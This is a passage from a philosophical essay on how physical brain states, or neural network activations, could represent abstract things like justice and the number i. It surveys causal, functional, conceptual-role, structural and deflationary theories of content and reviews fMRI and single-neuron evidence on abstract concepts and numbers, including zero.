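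Physicists can explain what property of the tea a thermometer responds to and, given a choice of scale, why 20 is the correct number and 25 isn't. Even if the analogy holds, the measurement view doesn't explain what makes "that the verdict was just" the correct label for Ana's state and "that the verdict was popular" an incorrect one. Field's account left nearly the same question open.

### Interpreters, information and the whole person

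Critics of materialism can object that a representation needs someone to interpret it. They can say that an odometer is useful only because drivers can read it, and there is no driver inside the brain. But suppose the manufacturer adds a lever that turns on a service light when the odometer's wheels reach 40,000. The lever responds to the position of the wheels, so it would work just as well if someone painted over the digits. A machine can therefore use a stored state without anyone interpreting it. This is only a partial answer, since engineers decided what the wheels would stand for. Materialists believe that no one designed the brain, so they need another account of how its states came to represent anything.

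Novella's definition of memory as stored information invites another objection. Cody (2015), in *Materialism or Nothing*, argues that information in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense has nothing to do with meaning. In Shannon's theory, a message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If Ana's jury was equally likely to convict or acquit, the news of its verdict carries one bit, because −log₂ ½ = 1. The result of a fair coin toss also carries one bit, because the formula uses only a message's probability, regardless of whether the message is about justice or coins.

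Cody is right that we can't learn what a brain state is about by counting bits. A capacity of 2.5 petabytes would only be a measure of how much a brain can store. He also infers that nerve signals aren't about anything, since they are only chemical and electrical impulses, but this doesn't follow. A phone company can measure a conversation in bits while ignoring what the speakers mean, and the conversation is still about something.

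Cody also argues that meaning guides people's memories in a way that no computation could. In his example, a man hears that he once offended his Aunt Bee and tries to work out how. He doesn't know when it happened or what he said, so he has no description of what he is looking for. Eventually he remembers a discussion of her finances, a subject she hates. Cody thinks a computer would need a precisely defined target. This argument was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now. A current language model that reads a transcript of the family's conversations can suggest which remark caused offence, even if nobody tells it to look for remarks about money. It may not understand offence as people do, but it doesn't need a precise description of the remark to find it.

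Egnor appeals instead to the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who argued in 2003 that much of neuroscience rests on a conceptual confusion they call the mereological fallacy. This is the mistake of attributing to a part of an animal something that makes sense only for the whole animal. On their view, people think and decide, and saying that brains do so is senseless rather than false. Egnor makes the same complaint about storage. The NESS quotes him comparing storing memories in a brain to stuffing mumbles into pockets.

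Crane discusses a typical target of this criticism, the neuroscientist Chris Frith's explanation of a visual illusion. In some pictures, shaded circles look like bumps, but they look like hollows if you turn the picture upside down. Frith explains that the brain has a built-in rule that light comes from above, and uses it to decide which circles are hollow. Crane defends this way of speaking. He argues that the same terms can sometimes describe both parts and wholes, since a brain and a person both have a weight. He adds that people can extend words to new cases without talking nonsense, as when they say that humans fly to Turin on aeroplanes, even though humans can't fly as birds do.

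The American philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further. He thinks that parts of the brain have beliefs in a weakened sense, much as a small child only "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor. He thinks these weakened states help explain how mechanical parts can make up a person who has full beliefs. But a brain process may look like reasoning without being reasoning. Crane mentions an illusion in which people see a white triangle that isn't there, and keep seeing it however much they learn about the picture. This is a reason to doubt that the visual system is drawing an inference, because inferences should respond to new information.

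A materialist can concede much of what Bennett and Hacker say and still hold that the brain stores representations. Perhaps Ana, and not her brain, believes that the verdict was just. Her brain could still contain the physical state that enables her to believe it. A library stores books without reading them, so storing is not something that only a whole person can do.

### Benacerraf's puzzle

Memories of events have an advantage over thoughts about numbers, because events have effects. In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski describes an engram as both carrying information about an event and connecting the person to that event through a chain of causes. Suppose you attended two very similar weddings in the same church. Your memory of one might describe the other equally well, but it is a memory of the wedding that produced it. The number three can't produce an engram, so no such chain could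 connect anyone to it.

Benacerraf published the classic version of this puzzle in 1973. He compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

A perfect number, such as 28 (1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14), is the sum of its smaller divisors. The two sentences seem to have the same structure, so if the one about cities is true because certain cities exist, the one about numbers should be true because certain numbers exist. People know about cities because they visit them or hear from others who have, but numbers don't affect anyone. If knowing about something requires a causal connection with it, as many philosophers believed at the time, then nobody knows any arithmetic.

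The causal requirement is probably too strong, since you can know that the sun will rise tomorrow even though that sunrise hasn't caused anything yet. Field later restated the puzzle without that requirement. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing explained this. But it is hard to see what could explain it if numbers have no influence on mathematicians. In *What we know about numbers and propositions and how we know it*, Soames (2023) still describes this knowledge as both commonplace and mysterious.

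Dualists, who think the mind is not physical, face the same puzzle, because a number that has no effects can't affect an immaterial mind either. Frege, who was not a materialist, thought that propositions exist independently of minds and that our minds can "grasp" them, as Segal explains in *Intentionality*. But "grasp" only names the relation we wanted to understand. A dualist could add that the mind has a special faculty for perceiving abstract objects, but would then have to explain why this faculty gets the right answers.

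Benacerraf's puzzle is mainly about knowledge, and it doesn't show that physical things can't represent numbers. A "3" written in chalk represents three, although the number had no effect on the chalk. The mark represents three because of people's conventions, but we need a different explanation for how a brain state represents a number.

Nominalists avoid the puzzle about knowledge by denying that numbers exist. Field, one of them, tried to show in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) that physics could in principle do without numbers. One can count without referring to numbers by replacing "There are exactly two apples on the table" with "There is an apple x on the table and a different apple y on the table, and every apple on the table is either x or y." For Field, "three is prime" is true according to the story of mathematics but not literally true, much as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker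 Street according to Conan Doyle's stories. Similarly, a nominalist can say that there are fair and unfair trials but no additional object called justice.

Nominalism doesn't remove Field's 1978 problem. Crane points out that replacing propositions with sentences isn't enough, since a sentence type such as "snow is white" is an abstract object too. A nominalist can use only particular sounds, inscriptions and brain states. The nominalist also still has to explain what makes thinking about three different from thinking about four, since these thoughts differ even if numbers don't exist, just as thinking about unicorns differs from thinking about dragons.

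Everyone in the dispute therefore has to explain what gives a thought its content, whether or not numbers exist and whether or not the mind is physical. That is why it is progress to ask what makes a brain state represent justice instead of where in the brain justice is, a question with no answer because justice has no location. The new question has several rival answers, which differ on what would have to change in a person's brain, history or surroundings for the state to represent something else. Critics can look for counterexamples to each answer, but they can no longer refute materialism just by observing that justice isn't a physical thing.

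## How can a physical state be about something abstract?

A theory of content is meant to explain why a brain state represents dogs rather than cats, or justice rather than popularity. Materialists need an explanation that doesn't depend on anything that already has meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the philosopher Paul Grice's account as an example that doesn't meet this requirement. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her listeners by getting them to recognise that very intention. This might explain how words get their meanings, but it relies on the speaker's intentions already being about something.

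The explanation also has to allow for mistakes. Colleen's spots can mean measles, in the way that smoke means fire, only if she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it. Ana's belief that the verdict was just is like the sentence, because she could be wrong.

Most theories of content belong to one of five families, though many philosophers combine ideas from several.

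### Causes and information

In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera, not because it looks like her, since it looks just as much like Trudy. Causal theories extend this idea to thoughts and hold that a brain state represents dogs because dogs cause it.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske based his 1981 version on information. As Cody's objection showed, counting the bits in a message doesn't tell us what the message is about. But mutual information, the measure that Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses, relates one thing to another:

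I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is our average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half the animals a child meets are dogs and half are foxes, so our uncertainty about the next animal is one bit. If a state in her brain is active for every dog and no fox, checking the state removes all the uncertainty, so the state carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the animal. If the state matches the animal only nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits.

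If a physical state represents something by carrying information about it, no one has to interpret the state for it to represent, which is what a materialist wants. This account also applies equally to brains and machines. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, on this account, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world.

But suppose the child's state is also active when she sees a fox at dusk. We want to say that she has mistaken the fox for a dog. Yet if the state's content is whatever it tracks, its content is "dog or fox at dusk", and she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984, because the theorist has to explain why the content is "dog" and not the disjunction. A related difficulty is that the child sees dogs by way of images on her retina, so the state tracks images of dogs at least as well as it tracks dogs.

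Measuring information more carefully doesn't help. A state that is active for every fox and never for a dog also carries one full bit about which animal is present. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches to the left for a cup on her right, although her visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

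Stampe counted only what causes the state in normal conditions. This excludes what causes it at dusk, but not retinal images, which also occur in normal conditions. Fodor suggested instead that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes didn't. Critics doubt that this one-way dependence holds unless we already assume that the state means "dog". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution has won general agreement, and most risk tacitly relying on meaning.

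Abstract objects are harder still to explain. Dogs cause some of our thoughts about dogs, but the addition function doesn't cause anything. Strictly speaking, a state can't carry information about *i* either, because the number never varies, so there is no uncertainty about its value to reduce. Causal theorists usually accept this and say that the right causal connection is sufficient for representation but not necessary. That protects the theory from counterexamples but doesn't explain the cases that Egnor cares about. A theorist can treat the thought of a unicorn as a combination of thoughts about horses and horns, which do exist. This doesn't work for "the square root of minus one", because its parts are also about abstract objects.

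Justice is a more promising case, because unjust acts have effects. An employer who withholds wages makes people hungry and angry, and a physical state could come to track such cases. But in a town where everyone condemns theft and nobody objects to slavery, someone might grow up with a state that is active for thefts and not for slave auctions. That state would track what the townspeople condemn, which is different from injustice if they are wrong about slavery.

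If the state instead tracks uses of a word, it is unclear why it represents justice rather than the word "justice". The same problem arises for the number *i*, which nobody has ever seen, although students see the letter in textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for Robert Rupert's theory, on which a state represents the kind of thing that is most effective at triggering it. If a toddler had often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but rarely seen a pig, her concept of a pig would represent the question rather than pigs.

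### Functions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) asks why a thought that blossoms are forming isn't about the sun shining or pigs flying. Function-based theorists answer by distinguishing what a state is for from whatever else accompanies it.

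The American philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1984. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and activity in part of the frog's brain triggers the snap. On Millikan's view, this activity represents food because it helped the frog's ancestors survive only when they caught food. If a frog snaps at a pellet thrown by an experimenter, the activity wrongly represents the pellet as food. The theory can therefore account for mistakes, which purely causal theories struggled to do.

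The teleological account doesn't entirely escape the disjunction problem. We could equally say that the frog's state has the function of detecting small, dark, moving things, since catching those was how its ancestors got fed. On that description, the frog made no mistake about the pellet. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists as the main objection that if a mechanism's function is indeterminate, what its states represent is indeterminate too. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs reacted to cardboard cutouts that looked and moved like worms as they did to real worms, but researchers still argue about whether the content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object".

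In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. This Swampman goes to the man's house and complains to his family about an unfair parking ticket. On Millikan's theory, nothing in his brain has a function because he has no ancestors and no past, so his complaint isn't about anything. Many people find this absurd. Some defenders reply that they want to explain representation in real organisms, and that an imaginary creature is no evidence about those.

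*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) summarises a more conciliatory reply from the British philosopher Nicholas Shea. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But as Swampman acts, gets feedback and learns, some of his states come to guide successful behaviour in a stable way, and they then have content. The functions that content depends on can come from learning as well as from evolution. This makes the result less absurd, though a critic can still object that Swampman's first remark sounds as meaningful as his later ones.

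Shea's reply also matters for abstract concepts and for machines. Evolution can't have selected any brain state for handling *i*, since mathematicians only began using square roots of negative numbers in the 16th century. But when an engineering student writes that *i* × *i* = 1, her teacher marks it wrong, and in time she develops states that reliably guide her to correct answers. The number doesn't have to cause any of this. It is less clear that these states are about a number, because their success seems to depend only on following the rules of algebra. That result would suit a nominalist but not a platonist.

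Someone can learn about justice in a similar way. A girl's parents praise her for cutting a cake into equal slices and scold her for taking the largest. Her states might then have the function of guiding fair division, or of guiding whatever earns praise. Fair division usually earns praise, but not when her parents favour her brother. We could look for a deeper explanation of why people teach children to share. But if the explanation is that fair communities have fewer fights, the function would be to keep the peace, and some peaceful arrangements are unjust.

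Trained neural networks don't have ancestors in Millikan's sense, but they have a history of correction. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a network's task is easier to identify than an animal's, because engineers train the network to improve a specific score. She adds that developers usually train a language model in several stages with different scores, and that it isn't obvious whether what a model picks up during a conversation counts as learning of the relevant kind.

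### Conceptual role

Someone who understands "and" will infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and will infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". It is hard to think of anything else she would need to know to understand the word. Supporters of conceptual role theories, such as the philosopher Ned Block, hold that much of our thinking gets its content from the part each mental state plays in inference and action.

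The theory works well for *i*. Anyone who treats *i* × *i* as −1 and otherwise follows the ordinary rules of algebra has to conclude that (2 + *i*)² = 4 + 4*i* − 1 = 3 + 4*i*. A state that guides all such calculations correctly has a role that fits *i* but not 3 or √2, although it fits −*i* equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conceptual role as a possible explanation of the mathematical concepts that causal theories leave out.

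The theory also suits the concept of justice. People who have the concept make characteristic inferences, even though unjust acts don't look or sound alike. For example, they infer that there is a reason to change an unjust tax, and that if two defendants did the same thing in the same circumstances, giving one a longer sentence needs a justification. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models, arguing that the models' internal states can have meaning through their relations to one another, even without a direct link to the things words refer to. Whether a model can learn enough of these relations from text alone is a separate dispute.

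The main worry about conceptual role theories is holism. If every inference contributes to a concept's content, people who disagree about anything relevant have different concepts. Suppose one judge infers "this is unjust" from "this is an execution", and another doesn't. On the holistic view, they mean different things by "unjust", so they aren't disagreeing about the death penalty. But they must be disagreeing, since one could persuade the other.

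A theorist could reply that only a few central inferences fix the content. This is plausible for *i*. A student who mistakenly believes that *i* has no square root still has the concept, and mathematicians can use the definition of *i* to show her that ((1 + *i*)/√2)² = *i*. But there is no agreed list of inferences that define justice, and some of the oldest arguments in philosophy are about what should be on it. Alternatively, the theorist could say that two people share a concept if their inferences are similar enough. The judges easily meet this standard because they agree about bribery, theft and rigged trials, but the theorist would still have to explain how much similarity is enough.

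Inferences alone might also leave a concept disconnected from the world. Someone could reason fluently about injustice and never recognise a case of it. One remedy Harding describes is a two-factor theory, which adds a separate relation between the state and what it refers to, but this brings back the problems of causal theories. The other is to use "long-armed" roles, which extend beyond the head to include both seeing someone withhold wages and going on strike over it. Block argued that the long-armed version is really a two-factor theory. The problem hardly arises for *i*, because there are no cases of *i* to recognise.

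### Structural correspondence

A map of Toronto lets someone work out how to get to the lake because its lines are arranged like the streets. In 1991, the American philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning, in which we reason about a stand-in and apply the conclusion to the real thing. Robert Cummins, another American philosopher, based a theory of mental content on the same idea. In his theory, a system of states represents a domain if there is a structure-preserving map between them. This is a rule *f* that pairs each state with something in the domain, such that whenever two states are related in a certain way, the things paired with them are related in a corresponding way.

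This theory also works for abstract objects, because structure doesn't have to cause anything. For example, a pointer that can point right, up, left or down can use these positions to stand for 1, *i*, −1 and −*i*. A quarter-turn anticlockwise then corresponds to multiplying by *i*. In symbols, if *f* gives the number each position stands for, and a quarter-turn moves the pointer from position *a* to position *b*, then *f*(*b*) = *i* × *f*(*a*). Two quarter-turns take the pointer from right to left, just as *i* × *i* = −1, and four bring it back to the right, just as *i*⁴ = 1. A person who had never studied algebra could find *i*³ by starting with the pointer at the right and making three quarter-turns.

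The British mathematician Max Newman published the classic objection to relying on structure in 1928. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world, but his argument applies here too. If a drawer contains a penny, a key, a stamp and a button, we can define a relation by listing that the penny leads to the key, the key to the stamp, the stamp to the button, and the button to the penny. The contents of the drawer then have the same structure as the pointer and the four numbers. We could do this with any four objects, so if we know only that some relation among the objects has this structure, we know only that there are at least four of them. Egan makes the same point in *How to Think about Mental Content*, arguing that such mappings are easy to find.

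Shea and others reply that the system has to use the relation. The pointer really moves from one position to the next, and a machine could use its movements to calculate. The relation in the drawer is only a list we made up, and it has no effect on the penny or the key. This answers Newman's objection about the drawer, but the pointer also has the same structure as the four seasons, with a quarter-turn for every three months. To decide whether it represents seasons or numbers, we have to look at what the machine does with it, so we have to return to functions.

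The same difficulty is greater for justice. A brain's states for a rigged trial and for stolen wages might be more similar to each other than either is to its state for a sunny day. But the states for a rigged trial and a fair trial would also be more similar to each other than either is to the sunny-day state, and so would the states for stolen wages and for wages paid in full. We can tell which states are about justice and which are about injustice by how they influence protest and punishment, but not by similarity alone.

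Landau and Keren apply similar reasoning to a much-discussed claim about neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks are converging on the same internal structure because they all approximate a single reality (the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis"). They compared which pairs of inputs different networks treat as similar, and found that the match improved as the networks got bigger and better, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues found that bigger networks also have more opportunities to match by chance. When they corrected for this, many of the matches disappeared, though more local ones remained. Landau and Keren argue that even a genuine match would show only that two networks organise their inputs alike, not what either network represents.

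### Deflationary views

Egan thinks it is a mistake to search for a natural relation that fixes content. She distinguishes two sorts of content. Mathematical content belongs to the function a mechanism computes. For example, a device computes addition if its states map onto numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. Cognitive content concerns things in the environment, such as cups and hands.

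One of Egan's examples is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for objects, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If your hand is at (20, 10) on a table marked in centimetres and a cup is at (50, 50), the difference is (30, 40), and your hand has to travel 50 centimetres. Egan points out that a mariner could use the same subtraction to plot a course from her ship to buried treasure. The mathematics would also stay the same if the mechanism were somewhere with no cups. For Egan, saying that the brain represents a cup is a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to understand.

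Theorists have good reasons to add the gloss. Egan told Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, that it lets them describe a process as accurate or inaccurate and pick out the important part of a complicated chain of causes, such as the fly in the frog's case. Nobody needs such a gloss for digestion, she says, because we don't expect a stomach's outputs to be rational given its inputs.

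The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed about 800 researchers, including neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and their results give her view some support. The neuroscientists were very reluctant to say that a brain area misrepresents anything, even if it responds to a house as it normally responds to a face. Favela and Machery conclude that neuroscientists use "representation" for natural signs like Colleen's spots as well as for things that can be wrong. Egan's explanation is instead that neuroscientists mostly mean correlation or causation and use the richer word because it is useful.

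The neurologist John Krakauer, who took part in the same discussion, thinks mental representations are real and not merely a way of talking. He says a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone of this, since patients can lose these representations. But he doubts that either information or structure in neurons will explain them.

On Egan's approach, a device that multiplies complex numbers has *i* in its mathematical content just as an adder has ordinary numbers, provided we can say which mappings count. Likewise, "this state represents justice" is a helpful description of a judge's brain if it helps us explain how she reaches good decisions, and there is no further fact to discover. Critics of materialism may feel that this concedes their point. The approach also faces a regress. If a state has content only because theorists find it useful to describe it that way, we can ask what gives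 the theorists' own thoughts about usefulness their content. Egan told Middlebrooks that we always attribute content for practical reasons, even to whole people. That is consistent, but the regress remains unless we can explain attributing content without mentioning content.

### Four tests

Experimenters don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. Harding takes conditions that several theories share and turns them into tests for neural networks, and Baker and colleagues sort research in neuroscience and computer science by similar conditions. Together they suggest four questions:

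1. Does the state carry information about the property?
2. Is the information in a form that the rest of the system could use?
3. Does the system actually use it?
4. Can the state be wrong?

Suppose a network reads descriptions of trials and recommends whether to allow an appeal, and we suspect that some of its activations represent whether the trial was fair. To answer the first question, we can train a probe on some of the descriptions and test it on others. Harding shows that the probe's average error on new cases, measured in bits, is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If half the trials were fair, we start with one bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an average error of 0.3 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about fairness.

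A powerful enough probe might compute which trials were fair even if the activations record only the words. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. For the second question, researchers therefore usually use only linear probes, which multiply each activation by a number and add up the results. Harding also recommends choosing the smallest probe that works. Both rules are rough guides to what the rest of the system can read. A linear probe may be too weak, because even single neurons can do more than add, or too powerful, because it can combine activity from cells that have no common connection.

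We can test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations so that probes can no longer tell fair trials from unfair ones, then checking whether its recommendations get worse. Harding gives a simpler example, where a language model must fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." If the model uses information about whether nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make the model about equally likely to choose "waves" and "wave". Removing only that information is difficult, because the same activations may also carry information about which noun is the subject.

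This test excludes much of the information that an object carries. Yetman notes that a map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink to a traveller, because she doesn't use that information to find her way. But researchers don't always show that a system uses a state before they write about it as a representation. Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some said they thought of representations as states that a system uses but published work that showed only information or usability, and none reported the reverse.

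The last question requires a standard of correctness, which for a network usually comes from its task. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If changing only the activations that indicate a verb makes the model accept the sentence, that is good evidence that those activations misrepresented the word. Similarly, if we change a network's activations for a fair trial to resemble those for an unfair one, the network should treat the trial as unfair rather than just produce nonsense.

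A failure can also come from misusing an accurate representation. Yetman gives the example of a good map of Toronto whose compass rose is turned the wrong way. He would get lost every time he used it, but it would still be a map. He therefore doesn't require a representation to lead to success, only to enable behaviour that stays much the same when conditions change slightly. For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds coherence, meaning that a model doesn't represent both a claim and its denial as true, and uniformity, meaning that it represents truth the same way across subjects.

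All these tests need labelled examples. For arithmetic with *i* we can calculate the labels, but for justice someone has to decide which court trials were fair. If all the labellers share a prejudice, a state that represents their opinion would pass the tests as easily as one that represents fairness. Experimenters can look for trials that the labellers judged wrongly, but first they have to decide for themselves which trials were fair.

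## What has been found in the brain?

Most of the evidence about abstract concepts in human brains comes from brain scans. These can show that a pattern of activity carries information about a concept, but not that the brain uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the brain, which they can do precisely only in animals.

### Abstract words in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the blood's oxygen content, which rises shortly after nearby neurons become active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In a 2019 experiment by Robert Vargas and Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University, each voxel measured about 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres, enough to hold roughly a million neurons.

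In the experiment described in *Measuring Abstract Concepts using fMRI and the Implicit Semantic Accessibility Procedure* (Vargas, 2022), nine people saw 28 abstract words, one at a time for three seconds each, and went through the set six times. Before the scan, they had written down three properties of each concept, and they thought about these when the word appeared. The university's announcement, *Faith, Truth and Forgiveness* (Kish, 2019), mentions justice as an example of an abstract concept, but "justice" wasn't one of the 28 words. The closest were "ethics", "crime", "exoneration" and "equality".

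The researchers trained a classifier on four of the six rounds and tested it on the average of the other two. For each test pattern, it ranked all 28 words from most to least likely. If the correct word is in position *r*, the score is 1 − (*r* − 1)/27, so first place scores 1 and guessing averages 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.82, which puts the correct word in about sixth place. When they trained it on eight people and tested it on the ninth, it averaged 0.74, or about eighth place. Both scores are far better than chance, though still well short of perfect.

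The classifier might have been detecting how the words look or sound. Leaving out the brain areas that process written word forms and basic sounds made little difference, lowering the first score only to 0.80. A follow-up provides a stronger check. Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, gave translations of the same words to seven native speakers of Mandarin. A classifier trained on speakers of one language and tested on speakers of the other averaged 0.65. The scores for individual words varied a lot:

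| Word | Between English speakers | Between Mandarin speakers | Across languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Crime | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ethics | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Exoneration | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The fourth legal word was "contract", and the four average 0.58 across languages, compared with 0.78 for the four scientific words. Translation may explain part of the gap, since English speakers tended to think of equality partly as a social matter, and Mandarin speakers as a mathematical one. Still, the evidence for a pattern shared across languages is weakest for some of the words closest to justice.

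Vargas and Just also looked for groups of voxels that responded similarly across the 28 words, and found three groups they could interpret in terms of meaning. One distinguished concepts that people represent mainly in words, such as ethics, from more perceptual ones, such as gravity. Another distinguished concepts external to oneself, such as causality, from internal ones, such as sadness. The third reflected social content. Ten people who hadn't been scanned rated the words on these three scales. Using the ratings and the length of each word, the researchers could predict the activity for a word they had left out of the model, with an average score of 0.78. The Mandarin study added a fourth scale, which measured how much a concept depends on rules.

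These scales place a concept only roughly, and many other concepts would share its position. In the English data, the three scales together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation analyzed, and the length of the printed word accounted for more of it than social content did.

Vargas and Just therefore have good evidence that brain activity carries information about abstract concepts in a form that a fairly simple classifier can decode, but no evidence that the brain uses this information. Their classifier may even have picked up the properties that people rehearsed, such as a courtroom for "crime", rather than the concept itself. And because people were actively thinking about each word, the scans recorded their thoughts at that moment, not whatever the brain stores when they aren't thinking about the concept.

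### What the patterns have in common with experience

A team led by Leonardo Fernandino at the Medical College of Wisconsin asked what kind of information such patterns carry. Two concepts can be similar in one respect and not in another. The college's *The Stuff of Thought is the Stuff of Experience* gives the example of a plate, which looks more like a frisbee than like a spatula but belongs with the spatula as kitchenware. The word "plate", meanwhile, most often occurs near "table".

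Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, scanned eight people reading 300 nouns and another 36 people reading 320, with 524 different nouns in all. They calculated how similar the brain activity was for every pair of nouns in each set, then compared these similarities with the predictions of several models. Some models used categories, and others used how often words occur near each other in text. The most successful model used people's ratings of 48 aspects of experience, including colour, pleasantness and causation. All of the models had some success with the first set of nouns, but once the researchers accounted for overlap between the models' predictions, only the ratings model still predicted the similarities across either full set.

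This is evidence that the structure of brain activity corresponds to the structure of experience. It is less informative about justice, because few of the 524 nouns were abstract. The first set included "fate" and "hygiene", while the second consisted of objects, such as animals and tools, and events, such as social gatherings. The college's account concludes that Plato and Descartes were "dead wrong", but some critics of materialism would have predicted this result. Thomas Aquinas, whom Feser follows, held that people need mental images to think, but that understanding itself has no bodily organ. On that view, a scanner detects the images and feelings that accompany a thought about fate, but not the thought itself.

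The critic would have to explain why the brain patterns that accompany abstract concepts are so similar from person to person. In *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) combined three experiments with 806 nouns and found that people's patterns were more alike for more abstract nouns. Two earlier studies that they cite found the opposite. *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* reports that when 24 people listened to the same stories, their patterns differed most in regions that represent social information, so patterns for a social concept like justice may vary more between people.

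*Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* found that researchers could identify concepts from brain scans of people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, about as well as from scans of healthy people. A brain can evidently keep a great deal of information about a concept even when the person has trouble putting it into words, which is why it matters whether a pattern is used as well as whether it can be detected.

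### Neurons for numbers, including zero

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which also lets researchers record single neurons. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her printed name. Such neurons, now called concept cells, are common in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. But Halle Berry is a person who can be seen, not an abstract concept, so explaining how the brain represents her is no harder for a materialist than explaining how it represents Egnor's cat.

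Numbers are a better test. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 585 neurons in nine patients doing simple sums. The numbers from 1 to 5 appeared as either dots or numerals, and the researchers varied the layout and appearance of the dots so that neither could explain a neuron's response to number. About 16% of the neurons were tuned to the number of dots. A neuron tuned to three, for example, fired most for three dots and progressively less for numbers further from three. A classifier using the activity of these neurons identified the number 65.6% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

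Only 3% of the neurons were tuned to numerals, and the classifier's accuracy with numerals was 38.8%. Six neurons were tuned to both dots and numerals, and four of them preferred the same number in both. A neuron that responds to three dots but not to "3" may represent the size of a visible group rather than the number three.

This problem is more acute for zero, because there is nothing to count. In *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) analysed 801 neurons in 17 patients who were judging whether numbers from 0 to 9 were odd or even. Of the 121 neurons tuned to the number of dots, 25 preferred a display with no dots. These neurons also fired more for one dot than for two. We would expect this if they represent no dots as the smallest quantity, next to one, but not if they only detect a blank display.

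The evidence about the numeral "0" is weaker. Fifteen of the 801 neurons were tuned to numerals, and six of those preferred "0", but the researchers' test would have classed about eight neurons as tuned to numerals by chance. No neuron responded to both the numeral and the empty display. However, *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain* found some overlap between the two forms of zero in signals from sensors that each pick up the activity of many neurons. The signals for an empty display were harder to tell apart from those for the numerals "1" and "2" than from those for "4" and "5", and the signals for the numeral "0" were similarly close to those for one or two dots. Perhaps the two forms of zero share a code in parts of the brain that the electrodes didn't reach.

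So the brain can have a distinctive state for zero, even though there are no objects to see, and that state is sensibly placed relative to those for other numbers. But a person can still see an empty display, whereas no display can show *i* objects.

None of these experiments tested whether patients rely on their zero neurons to judge zero, but a comparable test has been done on an artificial network. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) reports similar units in a network trained to recognise objects but not numbers. Removing those units made the network worse specifically at judging zero.

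### Changing a memory in a mouse

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried a cruder version of this test on rats in the first half of the 20th century. As *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation* recounts, he damaged different parts of the cortex to find where damage would erase a rat's memory of a maze. The rats did worse wherever the damage was, so he concluded that the engram was spread throughout the brain.

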